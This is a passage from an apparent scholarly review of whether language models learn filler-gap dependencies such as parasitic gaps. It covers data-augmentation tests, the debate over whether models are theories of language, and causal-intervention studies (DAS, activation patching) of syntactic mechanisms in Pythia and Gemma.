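Showing that the models support the argument is harder than showing that they don't refute it. The Wikipedia Transformer might have failed because its text contained too little evidence or because it was a poor learner. To test which, Lan and colleagues trained the same kind of model again on the Wikipedia text plus 200 sentences from new templates. The added sentences covered the two grammatical versions in each set, one with a filler and gaps and one with neither.

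Lan and colleagues made the added sentences simpler than the test sentences because they wanted the model to generalise and not just repeat what it had read. A typical added sentence was "I know who John's friendship with __ will annoy __ soon", whereas the test sentences put phrases such as "is going to" or a whole extra clause before the second verb.

| Test | Original text | With added sentences |
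|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, preference | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, difference | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board, preference | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board, difference | 56.7% | 97.2% |

Lan and colleagues reason that if the architecture could not represent these constructions, extra examples should not have helped. The examples did help, so the original failure was at least partly due to the training text. Wikipedia is roughly as long as eight years of a child's input, so the child's input is probably also too poor to learn the constructions from. If people nevertheless acquire them, they must bring something to learning that the network lacks.

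The result for across-the-board movement is impressive, but for parasitic gaps the model still chose the ungrammatical continuation in almost 95% of the sets with a filler. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that they needed only to show that the model could improve. They trained just one network on the new text, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Models trained on the added sentences may have learned something simpler than the construction. These sentences began much like the test sentences ("I know who John's ...") and ended with similar adverbs. Lan and colleagues note that a model could pass the difference test only by associating "who" with "soon" and "that" with "you", wherever the words appear. The added sentences, presumably split evenly between the two kinds, would have encouraged these associations.

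### Would a better learner have failed too?

Even if the model learned the constructions from the added sentences, the experiment shows only that it can use *direct* evidence. Step 4 also covers indirect evidence. A better learner might work out parasitic gaps from ordinary gaps, islands and coordination, which are all much more common. Lan and colleagues accept that the original text could contain such evidence that their model could not use, and they call their support for the poverty of the stimulus tentative. Dai and colleagues found that small networks learn some phenomena from sentences that do not contain them, which makes this possibility harder to dismiss.

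Lan and colleagues argue in their defence that these networks are not arbitrary learners. Engineers have spent decades improving them on language, so any hidden biases are more likely to help with wh-dependencies than to hinder. This is reasonable up to a point, but engineers chose designs that predict ordinary text well, and parasitic gaps are so rare that handling them badly barely reduces a model's overall accuracy. A design that is good at predicting text may therefore be poor at drawing the right conclusion from very few examples.

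A reading-group post, *Some thoughts on Lan et al. 2024* (2025), raises a related doubt about whether language models are linguistically neutral and how human-like their results would have to be. Lan and colleagues treat the models as stand-ins for a better general learner that does not exist yet, so the models don't need to resemble people. This avoids the objection about human-likeness but makes failures harder to interpret, because a model may lack an ability that the better learner would have.

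The comparison with children also depends on when children master these constructions. Lan and colleagues estimate that GPT-2's training text is at least a hundred times what children have heard by that point, which implies mastery by about the age of seven. If children instead mastered them at fifteen, they would have heard around 165 million words, nearly twice the length of the Wikipedia text, so the small models would have failed on less input than the children had received.

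### Rare words and awkward sentences

Some of the low scores arise because "you" is far more common than "soon", especially straight after a verb such as "bother". Pistotti and colleagues found that, averaged over the 8,064 parasitic-gap sets, the adverb was about 11.5 bits more surprising than the object, which corresponds to a probability roughly 3,000 times lower. Because of this difference, a model could have learned a great deal about parasitic gaps and still fail the preference test.

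Lan and colleagues replied that a good learner shouldn't be misled by word frequency, and that all seven models correctly preferred "yesterday" to "Mary" after "I know who you talked with". But "Mary" is a much rarer word than "you", so that comparison was easier. Their stronger answer is the difference test, which subtracts the advantage that "you" has in both contexts. Word frequency can explain much of the failure on the preference test, but not GPT-2's 68.8% on the difference test or the much lower scores of the small models.

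A more serious concern is that some of the sentences are ambiguous or awkward. In *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025), Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock point out that "John's talking to" can mean "John is talking to", which makes "I know who John's talking to" a complete sentence. People who can use "who" to mean "the person who" can read even the supposedly ungrammatical sentence as "I know that the person John is talking to is going to annoy you soon". Other items contain phrases such as "Bob's intent to talk to", which are awkward in any sentence.

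They removed the ambiguous items and tested GPT-2 again, then tried ten new sets they had generated with Gemini 2.5 Pro and checked by hand. The new sets used plainer subjects, as in "who the story about __ is likely to amuse __ soon", and names instead of pronouns as objects. *Exploring Gaps in the APS* used a larger collection, with 33 usable sets.

| Parasitic-gap sentences | Sets | Preference test | Difference test |
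|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues' originals | 8,064 | 5.6% | 68.8% |
| Originals without "John's talking to" and the like | 5,760 | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| First new collection | 10 | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Second new collection | 33 | 51.5% | 87.9% |

Removing the ambiguity made only a small difference, so ambiguity was not the main problem. The gains were larger with the new sentences, but these changed the subjects, the objects and the general plausibility at once, so it isn't clear which change mattered most. The new collections are also far smaller than the original. Still, 29 passes out of 33 is hard to reconcile with the view that GPT-2 has learned nothing relevant.

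### What GPT-2 knows about parasitic gaps

Each item in the second collection had eight versions, which differed in whether they had a filler, a gap in the subject and a gap after the verb. This let Pistotti and colleagues compare "who" with "that" while keeping everything else the same. The last column shows how much surprisal changed when "who" replaced "that", measured just after the gap or at the object in its place.

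| Gap in the subject | Gap after the verb | Example with "who" | Change with "who" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | who the story about __ is likely to damage __ severely | −2.61 bits |
| No | Yes | who the story about the politician is likely to damage __ severely | −3.50 bits |
| Yes | No | *who the story about __ is likely to damage the campaign | +1.32 bits |
| No | No | *who the story about the politician is likely to damage the campaign | +4.22 bits |

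All four changes are reliable and go in the direction a competent speaker would expect. Pistotti and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has robust knowledge of how fillers license gaps, even in sentences with parasitic gaps.

The third row is the most informative. If GPT-2 had treated the gap in the subject as the filler's only gap, "the campaign" should have been no more surprising after "who" than after "that". It was 1.32 bits more surprising, so the model still predicted another gap, although less strongly than when the subject had no gap. The comparison is imperfect because the version with "that" is also ungrammatical ("that the story about is likely to damage the campaign"), and an earlier error may affect the model's later predictions.

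None of the four comparisons tests the dependence that makes a gap parasitic. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its surprisal at the gap in the subject is the same in the good sentence, where a second gap follows, and the bad one, where none does. A better test would put the ordinary gap first. A model should then assign a higher probability to a gap after "Which report did you file __ without reading" than after "Which report did you file the letter without reading". Pistotti and colleagues list parasitic gaps in adjuncts as future work.

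Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, did use adjuncts, along with relative clauses, but had two larger models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, rate sentences from 1 to 5 instead of measuring surprisal. The 80 sets of sentences covered English and Norwegian. GPT-4's ratings for parasitic gaps in English were almost perfect. Its ratings for across-the-board movement matched the expected judgements in 83% of English items but only 29% of Norwegian ones. Lan and colleagues found the opposite pattern with GPT-3, which did worse on parasitic gaps than on across-the-board movement.

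Some of Johnsen's expected judgements are doubtful. He lists "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical but treats it as well formed when he discusses the results. The sentence is fine, because a pronoun can usually replace a parasitic gap in an adjunct. Ratings also have a drawback that surprisal lacks, because a model's training data may include linguistics papers that discuss parasitic gaps and mark them as good or bad.

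Johnsen takes the results as support for the view that grammar can be learned from the form of sentences alone, without innate constraints. They do support the idea that a very large amount of text contains enough evidence. But Lan and colleagues had already found high scores on the difference test for their two largest models, and nobody in this dispute thinks that a child hears as much language as GPT-4 was trained on. The most important re-tests for step 4 would use improved sentences on the small models, but Pistotti and colleagues tested only GPT-2. Until someone runs those re-tests, Lan and colleagues' evidence that a child-sized amount of text contains too little evidence rests on the less reliable sentences.

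### Are language models theories of language?

The parasitic-gap results are part of a broader dispute about what linguists can learn from language models. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that the models are genuine theories of language. He wrote that they learn grammar from text without innate rules, and that they work with probabilities, degrees of acceptability and memorised constructions, which Chomsky's tradition had treated as irrelevant. In his view, their success undermines strong claims that grammar is innate.

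Roni Katzir, one of Lan's co-authors, replied the same year that the models fail as theories of human language on every standard test. In one example, on across-the-board movement, he asked ChatGPT to choose between two sentences about a person "that Mary met yesterday and that John will talk to Ed about", one of which added "his new idea" after "about". ChatGPT chose the one with the addition, which leaves the second half of the coordination without a gap. Katzir also objected that engineers built the models as products, without trying to make them resemble people, and that a system with around a hundred billion parameters explains little even when it succeeds.

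In his lecture slides, Katzir (2026) compares a speaker's knowledge to a computer program. Universal Grammar is the programming language and the learning algorithm that all humans are born with. Children are not born with the rules of English, but must write the program for their local language. Katzir also distinguishes what is correct from what is likely. For example, "the keys to the cabinet is" is a likely mistake, which people make when distracted but can recognise given time. Lan and colleagues argue that a model that assigns this phrase a high probability has nothing separate that marks it as wrong.

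Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that language models are relevant to linguistics but do not replace it. They see the models as working demonstrations that a gradient, usage-based approach is possible, in which speakers build up grammar from the language they encounter and acceptability comes in degrees. The models can serve this purpose without resembling a child in every respect, and linguists still have to describe the structures the models have learned. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries from other researchers and a response.

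These positions conflict less over parasitic gaps than they seem to. Katzir can reject language models as theories of the mind and still use them to estimate how much information a corpus contains, as he did with Lan and Chemla. Piantadosi's case against innate grammar is weaker for any construction that models need thousands of years' worth of text to learn. Futrell and Mahowald's view is compatible with models failing on a few rare constructions, since a proof of concept does not have to cover every case.

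van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro question the comparison with learning itself. They argue that training a large model is more like very fast evolution, in which the environment is text. If so, a trained model that handles parasitic gaps might correspond to a child who already has an evolved endowment, and its success would not show that the endowment is unnecessary. This is a better reply to GPT-3 than to a small network that starts from random settings and reads no more than a child hears, because that network has to get everything from the same amount of language as the child.

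## Moving the filler signal between sentences: the Pythia experiments

In all the experiments so far, researchers judged a model by its predictions. Even Rozner and Shain, who altered their model first, measured only what it then predicted. But different mechanisms can produce the same predictions. Two totals in a spreadsheet may always agree because both formulas use the same cell, or because someone typed the same figure into two cells. You can't tell which by looking at more totals, but you can by changing one cell and checking whether both totals change.

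Boguraev and colleagues ran similar experiments on Pythia, the model family that Rozner and Shain also used. They looked for an internal signal that distinguishes sentences with a filler from sentences without one, copied its value from one sentence into another, and checked whether the model now predicted a gap. They then tested whether a signal found in some constructions had the same effect in a different one.

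### Layers and the residual stream

A Transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update for each token's vector, partly using information from earlier tokens, and adds it to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

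In "Who did the man like", the vector for "like" starts with no information about "who". To predict a question mark, the model has to bring that information to "like", either directly or through the words in between. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, point out that the residual stream is a bottleneck, because at every layer information about the filler has to be in the vector of at least one token to affect the prediction.

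The paper's case study used sentences like "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of __". In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the filler signal passed through several words to reach the end of the sentence. After 2,000 training steps, the route included only the filler, the "the" after it and the last word. After 10,000 steps, it also included the main verb.

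The same vectors contain everything else the model uses, such as the meaning of each word and the tense of the verb, so an experimenter has to change the information about the filler without disturbing the rest.

### Changing a single direction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced a method for this, distributed alignment search (DAS), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Boguraev and colleagues used the one-dimensional version from *CausalGym*, which assumes that a yes-or-no property, such as whether there is a filler, corresponds to a single direction in the space of possible vectors.

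The method needs a minimal pair. The base sentence, "Did the man like", normally continues with "him". The source sentence, "Who did the man like", normally continues with a question mark. Take the vectors for "like" at the same layer, and call them b in the base sentence and s in the source sentence. Replacing b with s would carry over every difference between them. DAS carries over only the difference along a direction a, which has a length of 1:

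new vector = b + ((s − b) · a) a

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results. This example uses vectors of two numbers, b = (1, 2), s = (4, −1) and a = (0.6, 0.8). Real vectors are much longer, but the arithmetic is the same.

- The difference s − b is (3, −3).
- Its size along a is (3 × 0.6) + (−3 × 0.8) = −0.6.
- Multiplying a by −0.6 gives (−0.36, −0.48).
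- Adding this to b gives (0.64, 1.52).

Along a, the new vector has the source's value of 1.6 instead of the base's 2.2. In the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), it keeps the base's value of −0.4, although the source's is 3.8. The intervention has copied one property of the source and left everything else in the base unchanged.

The model then processes the rest of the base sentence with the new vector in place. If *a* represents the presence of a filler, the model should now predict a question mark after "Did the man like".

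To find the direction a, the experimenters start with a random direction, apply the intervention and calculate the surprisal of the question mark. They adjust a to lower the surprisal, keeping the model's weights fixed, and repeat the process on many sentence pairs. Boguraev and colleagues used 200 sentences and their 200 partners for each training set, so that a had to work for removing a filler as well as for adding one. They trained a separate direction at every layer and at each word from the filler onwards.

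### Measuring the effect

Arora and colleagues' measure, ODDS, compares the two possible next words before and after the intervention:

ODDS = log [P(him) / P(?)] before + log [P(?) / P(him)] after

As an invented example, suppose that the intervention lowers the probability of "him" from 0.20 to 0.02 and raises that of the question mark from 0.01 to 0.10. "Him" was 20 times as likely as the question mark and is now a fifth as likely, so the odds have changed by a factor of 100. With natural logarithms, the score is ln 20 + ln 5, or about 4.6.

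A score of zero means no effect. The score can be positive even if the same word remains likelier. For example, if "him" went from 20 times as likely as the question mark to 5 times as likely, the score would be ln 20 − ln 5, or about 1.4.

MAX ODDS is the highest average score of any layer at a given word. Boguraev and colleagues use it to find where the signal is strongest. For some comparisons they also divide it by the score on the kind of sentence used in training, so that 1 means the direction works as well on the new sentences.

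*CausalGym* compared DAS with six other ways of finding a direction, on 29 grammatical tasks. In the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, DAS averaged 9.58, and the second-best method, a linear probe, averaged 3.48. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise the property from the vectors.

Much of this advantage comes from training DAS directly on the model's output. Arora and colleagues replaced the correct next words with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", and DAS often found directions that produced those too. Once they subtracted the score for arbitrary words, DAS's score fell to 2.99, below the probe's 4.08. A high score on the training construction is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction. Transfer to another construction is better evidence, because DAS was not trained to produce it.

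### Seven constructions and two controls

Boguraev and colleagues wrote four templates for each of seven constructions. The missing object was either a person or a thing, and the filler and gap were either in the same clause or separated by a clause boundary. The table shows the single-clause templates. A slash separates the version with a filler from the version without one.

| Construction | Person | Thing | Next word with a filler | Next word without a filler |
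|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who/that the man liked | I know what/that the man built | full stop | him, it |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who/if the man liked | I wonder what/if the man built | full stop | him, it |
| Main-clause question | Who did/Did the man like | What did/Did the man build | question mark | him, it |
| Relative clause | The boy who/and the man liked | The chair which/and the man built | was | him, it |
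| Cleft | It was the boy/clear that the man liked | It was the chair/clear that the man built | full stop | the (boy), the (chair) |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who/That the man liked | What/That the man built | was | it |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man/the man liked | Actually, the chair the man/the man built | full stop | the (boy), the (chair) |

One control tested number agreement, as in "The boy that the man liked is" and "The boys that the man liked are". Choosing the verb requires information from a similar distance back, but the two versions do not differ in whether there is a filler.

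The other control tested whether a direction merely represented the choice between predicting a full stop and predicting "him". It compared "Today that boy ran", which can end there, with "Today that boy liked", which needs an object such as "him". If the direction represented only this choice, its value would differ between "ran" and "liked", and the intervention would work on this pair too.

The main results come from the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. Boguraev and colleagues repeated the experiments on the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using fewer test sentences, and got largely the same results.

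### Testing on a construction left out of training

In the main test, they trained each direction on six constructions and tested it on the seventh. The left-out construction scored significantly higher than both controls at every word in single-clause sentences and at nearly every word in two-clause sentences. The effect also held when the training sentences were about people and the test sentences were about things, or the reverse.

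Leaving a construction out of the training set mattered less later in the sentence. At the filler, the regression coefficients imply an average MAX ODDS of about 2.6 for constructions in the training set and 1.3 for those left out. At the verb, just before the gap, the averages are about 9.3 and 8.8, not a reliable difference. This makes sense because the constructions begin with different words but all require the same decision at the verb about whether an object should follow.

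This is good evidence that the constructions share an internal representation, which behavioural tests could not show. It is weaker evidence that they share all the components that compute it. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, point out that different components of a model could produce similar vectors in the residual stream. Two constructions might then have the same signal at the verb even if the model computed it differently in each.

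Training on the other six constructions helped noticeably less when the held-out construction was an embedded question or a relative clause. Either the model processes these constructions differently, or transfer between constructions is stronger one way than the other. To find out which, Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on one construction at a time.

### Sources and sinks

They treated the seven constructions as points in a network, connected by arrows. An arrow from clefts to pseudo-clefts, for example, represents how well a direction trained on clefts works on pseudo-clefts. They kept only the arrows above a minimum strength and counted how many other constructions each construction was connected to, then repeated the count for many minimums. A construction with many strong outgoing arrows is a source, and one with many strong incoming arrows is a sink.

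Their hypothesis was that common constructions would be sources and rare ones sinks. A model sees enough embedded questions to develop a reliable way of processing them. It sees few pseudo-clefts, so it might process those with what it has learned from questions. They counted each construction in a collection of 16,622 English sentences from the web and listed its linguistic features:

| Construction | Count | Type of filler | Inside what kind of phrase? | Fronted for emphasis or contrast? |
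|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | 504 | wh-word | Noun phrase | No |
| Embedded question (both kinds) | 308 | wh-word | Verb phrase | No |
| Main-clause question | 82 | wh-word | None | No |
| Cleft | 20 | none | Verb phrase | Yes |
| Pseudo-cleft | 6 | wh-word | None | Yes |
| Topicalisation | 6 | ordinary phrase | None | Yes |

(For this analysis, they classified clefts as having a silent filler, although their templates put "the boy" in the filler's position.)

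The results partly fit the hypothesis. Rare constructions tended to receive more transfer, and there was a weaker tendency for common ones to supply it. Transfer into pseudo-clefts was particularly strong. But relative clauses, the most common construction, were poor sources, and topicalisation, tied for the rarest, received surprisingly little transfer, although Desai and Nair describe it as a sink.

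Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to how similar the constructions are to one another. Topicalisation is the only construction with an ordinary phrase as its filler, and it shares few features with the frequent constructions. Pseudo-clefts are just as rare, but they start with "who" or "what", as questions do. Relative clauses are the only construction inside a noun phrase, so what the model learns from them may not apply well to the other constructions.

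A regression supports the idea that similar constructions share more. Transfer between constructions inside the same kind of phrase was stronger at all four words. Having the same type of filler strengthened it at the filler and at "the". Fronting for the same kind of reason and having the same order of subject and auxiliary each strengthened it at the first three words.

The explanation is plausible, but seven constructions are very few for separating frequency from four kinds of similarity. The researchers also proposed it for topicalisation and relative clauses after seeing that these did not fit the frequency pattern. Some of the features overlap with the choice of output word. For example, all three constructions inside a verb phrase continue with a full stop, which may partly explain why they transfer well to one another at the verb. The regression also appears to include each construction's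 transfer to itself, where every feature matches automatically.

The explanation from frequency is also a claim about how the models learned, but the experiment examined only fully trained models. It therefore cannot show that the models learned questions first and then used what they had learned to process pseudo-clefts. Boguraev and colleagues also acknowledge that Transformers may be better suited to some constructions, regardless of how often those constructions occur.

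### Across a clause boundary

Syntactic theories usually treat a dependency across two clauses as a longer version of the dependency within one clause. Boguraev and colleagues tested whether directions trained on "I know who the man liked" also worked on "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They applied the direction for "the" at both occurrences of "the", the direction for the noun at both "nurse" and "man", and so on.

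The directions worked well at "who", the first "the" and "nurse". This is expected, because the model reads from left to right and nothing up to that point indicates that a second clause is coming. The effect dropped at "said" and stayed low at the second "the". It then recovered gradually and was clearly above the controls at "liked", but directions trained on two-clause sentences did much better.

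Boguraev and colleagues conclude from this that the model uses different mechanisms in main and embedded clauses, which may be too strong. In a single clause, the gap comes right after "liked", so the direction trained there may represent "there is a gap here". That would be wrong at "said", where a good model should still be keeping track of the filler. A single mechanism with one state before the gap and another at the gap would produce the same drop. The verbs also differ, since "said" introduces a clause and the directions were trained on verbs that do not.

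The directions trained on two-clause sentences had an effect at nearly every word between the filler and the gap. So the model carries information about the filler through the middle of the sentence, as one would expect from both movement and slash accounts. This information apparently takes a different form just before a gap.

### Matching animacy

The grammatical rule for gaps does not depend on animacy. If the model had one purely structural signal for fillers, a direction trained on sentences about people should work equally well on sentences about things.

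It did not. The table gives the average MAX ODDS implied by the coefficients of their regression for single-clause sentences.

| Test sentences | Filler | "the" | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction in training set, same animacy | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 11.6 |
| Construction in training set, different animacy | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| Construction left out, same animacy | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
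| Construction left out, different animacy | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 6.8 |

Matching animacy had a reliable effect at all four words. It made a large difference even when the construction was in the training set, with 11.6 at the verb for the same animacy and 7.1 for different animacy. More surprisingly, animacy mattered more than the construction at the verb, where a direction worked better on an unfamiliar construction with the same animacy (10.8) than on a familiar one with different animacy (7.1).

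The larger models were no less sensitive to matching animacy. The coefficient for matching animacy at the verb was 2.13 in the model with 1.4 billion parameters, 2.18 in the one with 2.8 billion and 2.45 in the one with 6.9 billion. Matched and mismatched sentences differ by twice the coefficient. Desai and Nair later found a smaller effect of the same kind in a much smaller model.

Boguraev and colleagues call this possible evidence of a "lexical boost", after the effect of repeated verbs in human priming. But two sentences can match in animacy without sharing a filler or a verb, so a lexical boost is only one of at least three possible explanations.

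One explanation is that the signal is tied to particular words. The model might have learned that "who" predicts a gap and, separately, that "what" does. This fits the results at the filler itself, where the score for left-out constructions was only 0.5 when animacy differed. Geiger and colleagues report a similar case in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They found that a direction that seemed to represent whether one word's meaning entails another's could be broken down into representations of the individual words.

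Particular fillers cannot be the whole explanation, though. At the verb, a direction still scored 6.8 when both the construction and the animacy were new, changing the odds by a factor of about 900. The type of filler also mattered less later in the sentence. In the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion models, having the same type had no reliable effect at the noun or the verb, although it did at the verb in the 2.8-billion model.

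Alternatively, the signal may depend on meaning. The model could represent a missing person differently from a missing thing, because the difference helps predict what comes next. In that case, sensitivity to animacy would be a useful part of the mechanism. The filler's grammatical number also has to reach the gap, so a representation that recorded only the presence of a filler would be inadequate in any case.

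The model may instead have a single shared signal that DAS measures imperfectly. Each training set contained fillers of only one animacy, so nothing in the training encouraged DAS to separate "there is a filler" from "the missing object is a person", and it could mix the two if that improved the score. Boguraev and colleagues allow for this, but suggest that the categories may be fuzzy in people too. Kumon and Yanaka argue more generally that DAS overfits to its training sentences. They add that the two animacy conditions share some output words, which makes the test across animacy easier than one with entirely new words, so the transfer that remained may look stronger than it should.

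The materials are also likely to cause measurement problems. In the examples, sentences about people use the verb "liked" and sentences about things use "built", and in four of the seven constructions the next word in the version without a filler changes from "him" to "it". A direction that lowers the probability of "him" will be less effective when the competing word is "it". The control with "ran" and "liked" shows that the directions do more than shift probability between a full stop and "him", but they could still be partly fitted to those words.

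DAS alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar limit in a later paper on grammatical number, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. If transfer from English to Arabic were weaker because Arabic has a special form for two of something, DAS could detect the weaker transfer but not identify its cause. For animacy, the safest conclusion is that Pythia's filler signal is partly shared between people and things. The weaker transfer could reflect meaning, measurement or both.

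### What topicalisation adds

Topicalisation could help to separate these explanations, because its filler is an ordinary noun phrase. Neither "Actually, the boy the man liked" nor "Actually, the chair the man built" contains "who" or "what". If a direction trained on "who" questions worked better for "the boy" than for "the chair", a representation of the word "who" could not be the reason. The output words should not be the reason either, since ODDS compares the same two single tokens, a full stop and "the", in both sentences. The meaning of the filler and the choice of verb would remain as possible explanations.

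The regression on animacy combines all seven constructions, so it does not show how large the effect was in topicalisation. Any difference there may also be harder to detect because topicalisation had weak links with the other constructions. Clefts are a useful second case because they have "the boy" and "the chair" in the same position. Clefts and topicalisation tended to have similar patterns of transfer, so some of the transfer into topicalisation may have come from clefts, where the model had already been given a noun phrase in place of a wh-word.

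Another weakness of the topicalisation template is that it is ambiguous. Without a comma after "the boy", "Actually, the boy the man liked" could also begin a sentence such as "Actually, the boy the man liked was kind", where "the man liked" is a relative clause without a wh-word. Relative clauses are far more common than topicalisation, so the model may well have processed the words that way. Both readings have a gap after "liked", so a direction that worked here would not necessarily show that the model had connected questions to topicalisation.

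A comma would make the intended structure clearer. For animacy, keeping the verb the same would also help, as in "The boy, the man liked" and "The chair, the man liked", so that only the filler differs.

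## Locating the dependency, and testing it on new words and languages

A direction that works at "liked" shows that the model has information about the filler there, but not how that information got there. Kumon and Yanaka traced its route through individual model components with a method that involves no training. They also argued that directions like those Boguraev and colleagues learned in 2025 might depend on particular words. In August 2026, Boguraev's group responded with a new control and a test across seven languages.

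Experiments that intervene on the model are still fairly rare. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in Transformers and found that only 19% did this.

### Attention heads, MLP blocks and patching

Each layer of a Transformer contains several attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network). Only the heads move information from one word to another. At each word, a head assigns weights to that word and the words before it, and the weights add up to 1. The head computes a vector from each of these words and outputs their weighted sum. If a head at "liked" in "I know who the man liked" assigns a weight of 0.8 to "who", most of its output comes from "who". The layer adds this output to the residual stream, so the vector for "liked" contains information about the filler.

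An MLP block processes each word's vector separately, so it cannot move information from "who" to another word. It can transform information already in a vector, for instance by using evidence of a filler to raise the probability of a full stop.

Activation patching tests one component at a time:

1. Run the model on the source sentence, "I know who the man liked", and save the output of one head at "liked".
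2. Run it on the base sentence, "I know that the man liked", but replace that head's output with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers continue, and measure how far the prediction moves from "him" to the full stop.

DAS replaces only the value along a direction learned from examples, whereas patching replaces the component's whole output. Patching therefore needs no training and can't overfit, but it copies everything that differs between the two sentences. Even in a good minimal pair, where only the filler differs, this includes which word the filler is.

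### Fifteen constructions and a larger vocabulary

Kumon and Yanaka tested the seven filler-gap constructions from the earlier Pythia experiments. They also tested the negative polarity items "any" and "ever", which need licensing too. "No student has read any of the books" is fine, but "The student has read any of the books" is not. The eight licensing contexts included negation, questions, superlatives, "only" and clauses with "if". As a control, the researchers used pairs such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". Completing these phrases requires a fact about a word a similar distance back, but no syntactic dependency.

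They measured the effects with a modified version of ODDS. For filler-gap sentences, it gives the same result as the original. For the other sentences, it uses only the probability of "any" or "ever" in the two contexts, because the alternative, "some", is usually grammatical in both.

The earlier templates had few possible next words, so a preference for one word could easily be mistaken for a grammatical mechanism. Kumon and Yanaka drew on a vocabulary of 4,275 words and varied the fillers and the next words. For each construction, they wrote one template for the DAS training sentences and an ordinary test set, and another for a test set with entirely different vocabulary. They tested Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion.

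### From the filler to the verb

In Pythia 1B, the smallest of the three Pythia models, the same few heads stood out at the verb in all seven filler-gap constructions. The most important were 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2. (Head 7.5 is head 5 in layer 7, counting from zero.) The model has 128 heads in total. From the patching results, Kumon and Yanaka reconstructed this path:

- In the early layers, MLP blocks at the filler encode its role in the sentence.
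- In the middle layers, the three heads carry this information to the verb. The effect of patching the whole vector at the verb rises sharply around layer 7, where two of the heads are.
- In the later layers, MLP blocks at the verb process the information further and produce the prediction.

The sentences about capitals showed a different pattern, so these heads probably don't retrieve just any earlier word. The heads also stood out in 20 naturally occurring sentences with embedded questions. The larger Pythia models and both Gemma models again had a common pattern across the filler-gap constructions, although in Gemma the scores were higher for relative clauses than for the other constructions.

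"Any" and "ever" had no such common mechanism. After "no", some of the important attention outputs were in earlier layers. Conditionals and superlatives relied on still other components. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that licensing "any" depends on meaning as well as structure, and that the relevant meaning varies between contexts. The templates may account for some of the contrast, because all seven filler-gap templates end with "the", a noun and a verb, while the contexts for "any" vary much more. The naturally occurring sentences reduce this concern, but only for embedded questions.

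The patching and DAS experiments are more convincing together than either is alone, because each addresses a weakness of the other. Patching can show which heads produce the signal, but a direction in the residual stream can't. However, patching copies a head's whole output, so it wouldn't reveal whether the same heads carry different information in different sentences, such as a missing person in one and a missing thing in another. A DAS direction that transfers between constructions is better evidence that the information is similar.

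Neither set establishes that the model needs these three heads. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested the influence of four heads in the small version of GPT-2 that, at a verb, tend to put their largest weight on its subject. In sentences such as "The woman by the window is", they forced all four heads to put their whole weight on "window" and compared the probabilities of "amused" and "dusty". On their scale, 1 means that the model chooses as it does when "woman" is the only noun, and 0 means that it chooses as it does when "window" is. The average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. This effect was not reliably larger than that of redirecting four random heads, but it was reliably larger on another measure that used every possible next word. The model seems to have had other ways of identifying the subject.

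Kumon and Yanaka have stronger grounds for singling out their three attention heads, because they chose them by their effect on the model's predictions rather than by which words they attend to. The model could still have other components that can do the same job. A direct test would be to switch off the three heads and compare the damage with that from switching off three others.

### Common constructions settle first

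Kumon and Yanaka also patched six versions of Pythia saved during training, from step 1,000 to the final step, 143,000. They focused on embedded questions and the much rarer pseudo-clefts. In both, the effects grew throughout training, faster in the earlier layers than in the later ones.

The effects of patching the residual stream had almost reached their final size by step 4,000 in embedded questions, but were still below it at step 10,000 in pseudo-clefts. The effects of single heads developed sooner, and again did so earlier in embedded questions than in pseudo-clefts.

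The order of learning fits the 2025 study's suggestion that a model processes rare constructions with what it has learned from common ones. It would also fit a model that learned each construction separately, at a speed set by its frequency, and ended up with the same efficient solution for all of them. Training a model on text without embedded questions would help distinguish these possibilities, since the model should then do worse on pseudo-clefts only if processing them depends on what it learns from questions.

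### Turning up the three heads

To check whether the heads matter outside their own templates, Kumon and Yanaka used *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a standard benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs in twelve categories of English grammar. Seven sets test filler-gap dependencies, as in "Brett knew what many waiters find" and the ungrammatical "Brett knew that many waiters find". Eight test islands. A model passes a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the whole grammatical sentence than to the ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%.

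| | Filler-gap pairs | Island pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 60.2% | 57.2% |
| Gulordava LSTM | 73.9% | 46.6% |
| Transformer-XL | 66.6% | 48.4% |
| GPT-2 | 81.3% | 70.6% |
| Individual people | 86.9% | 84.9% |

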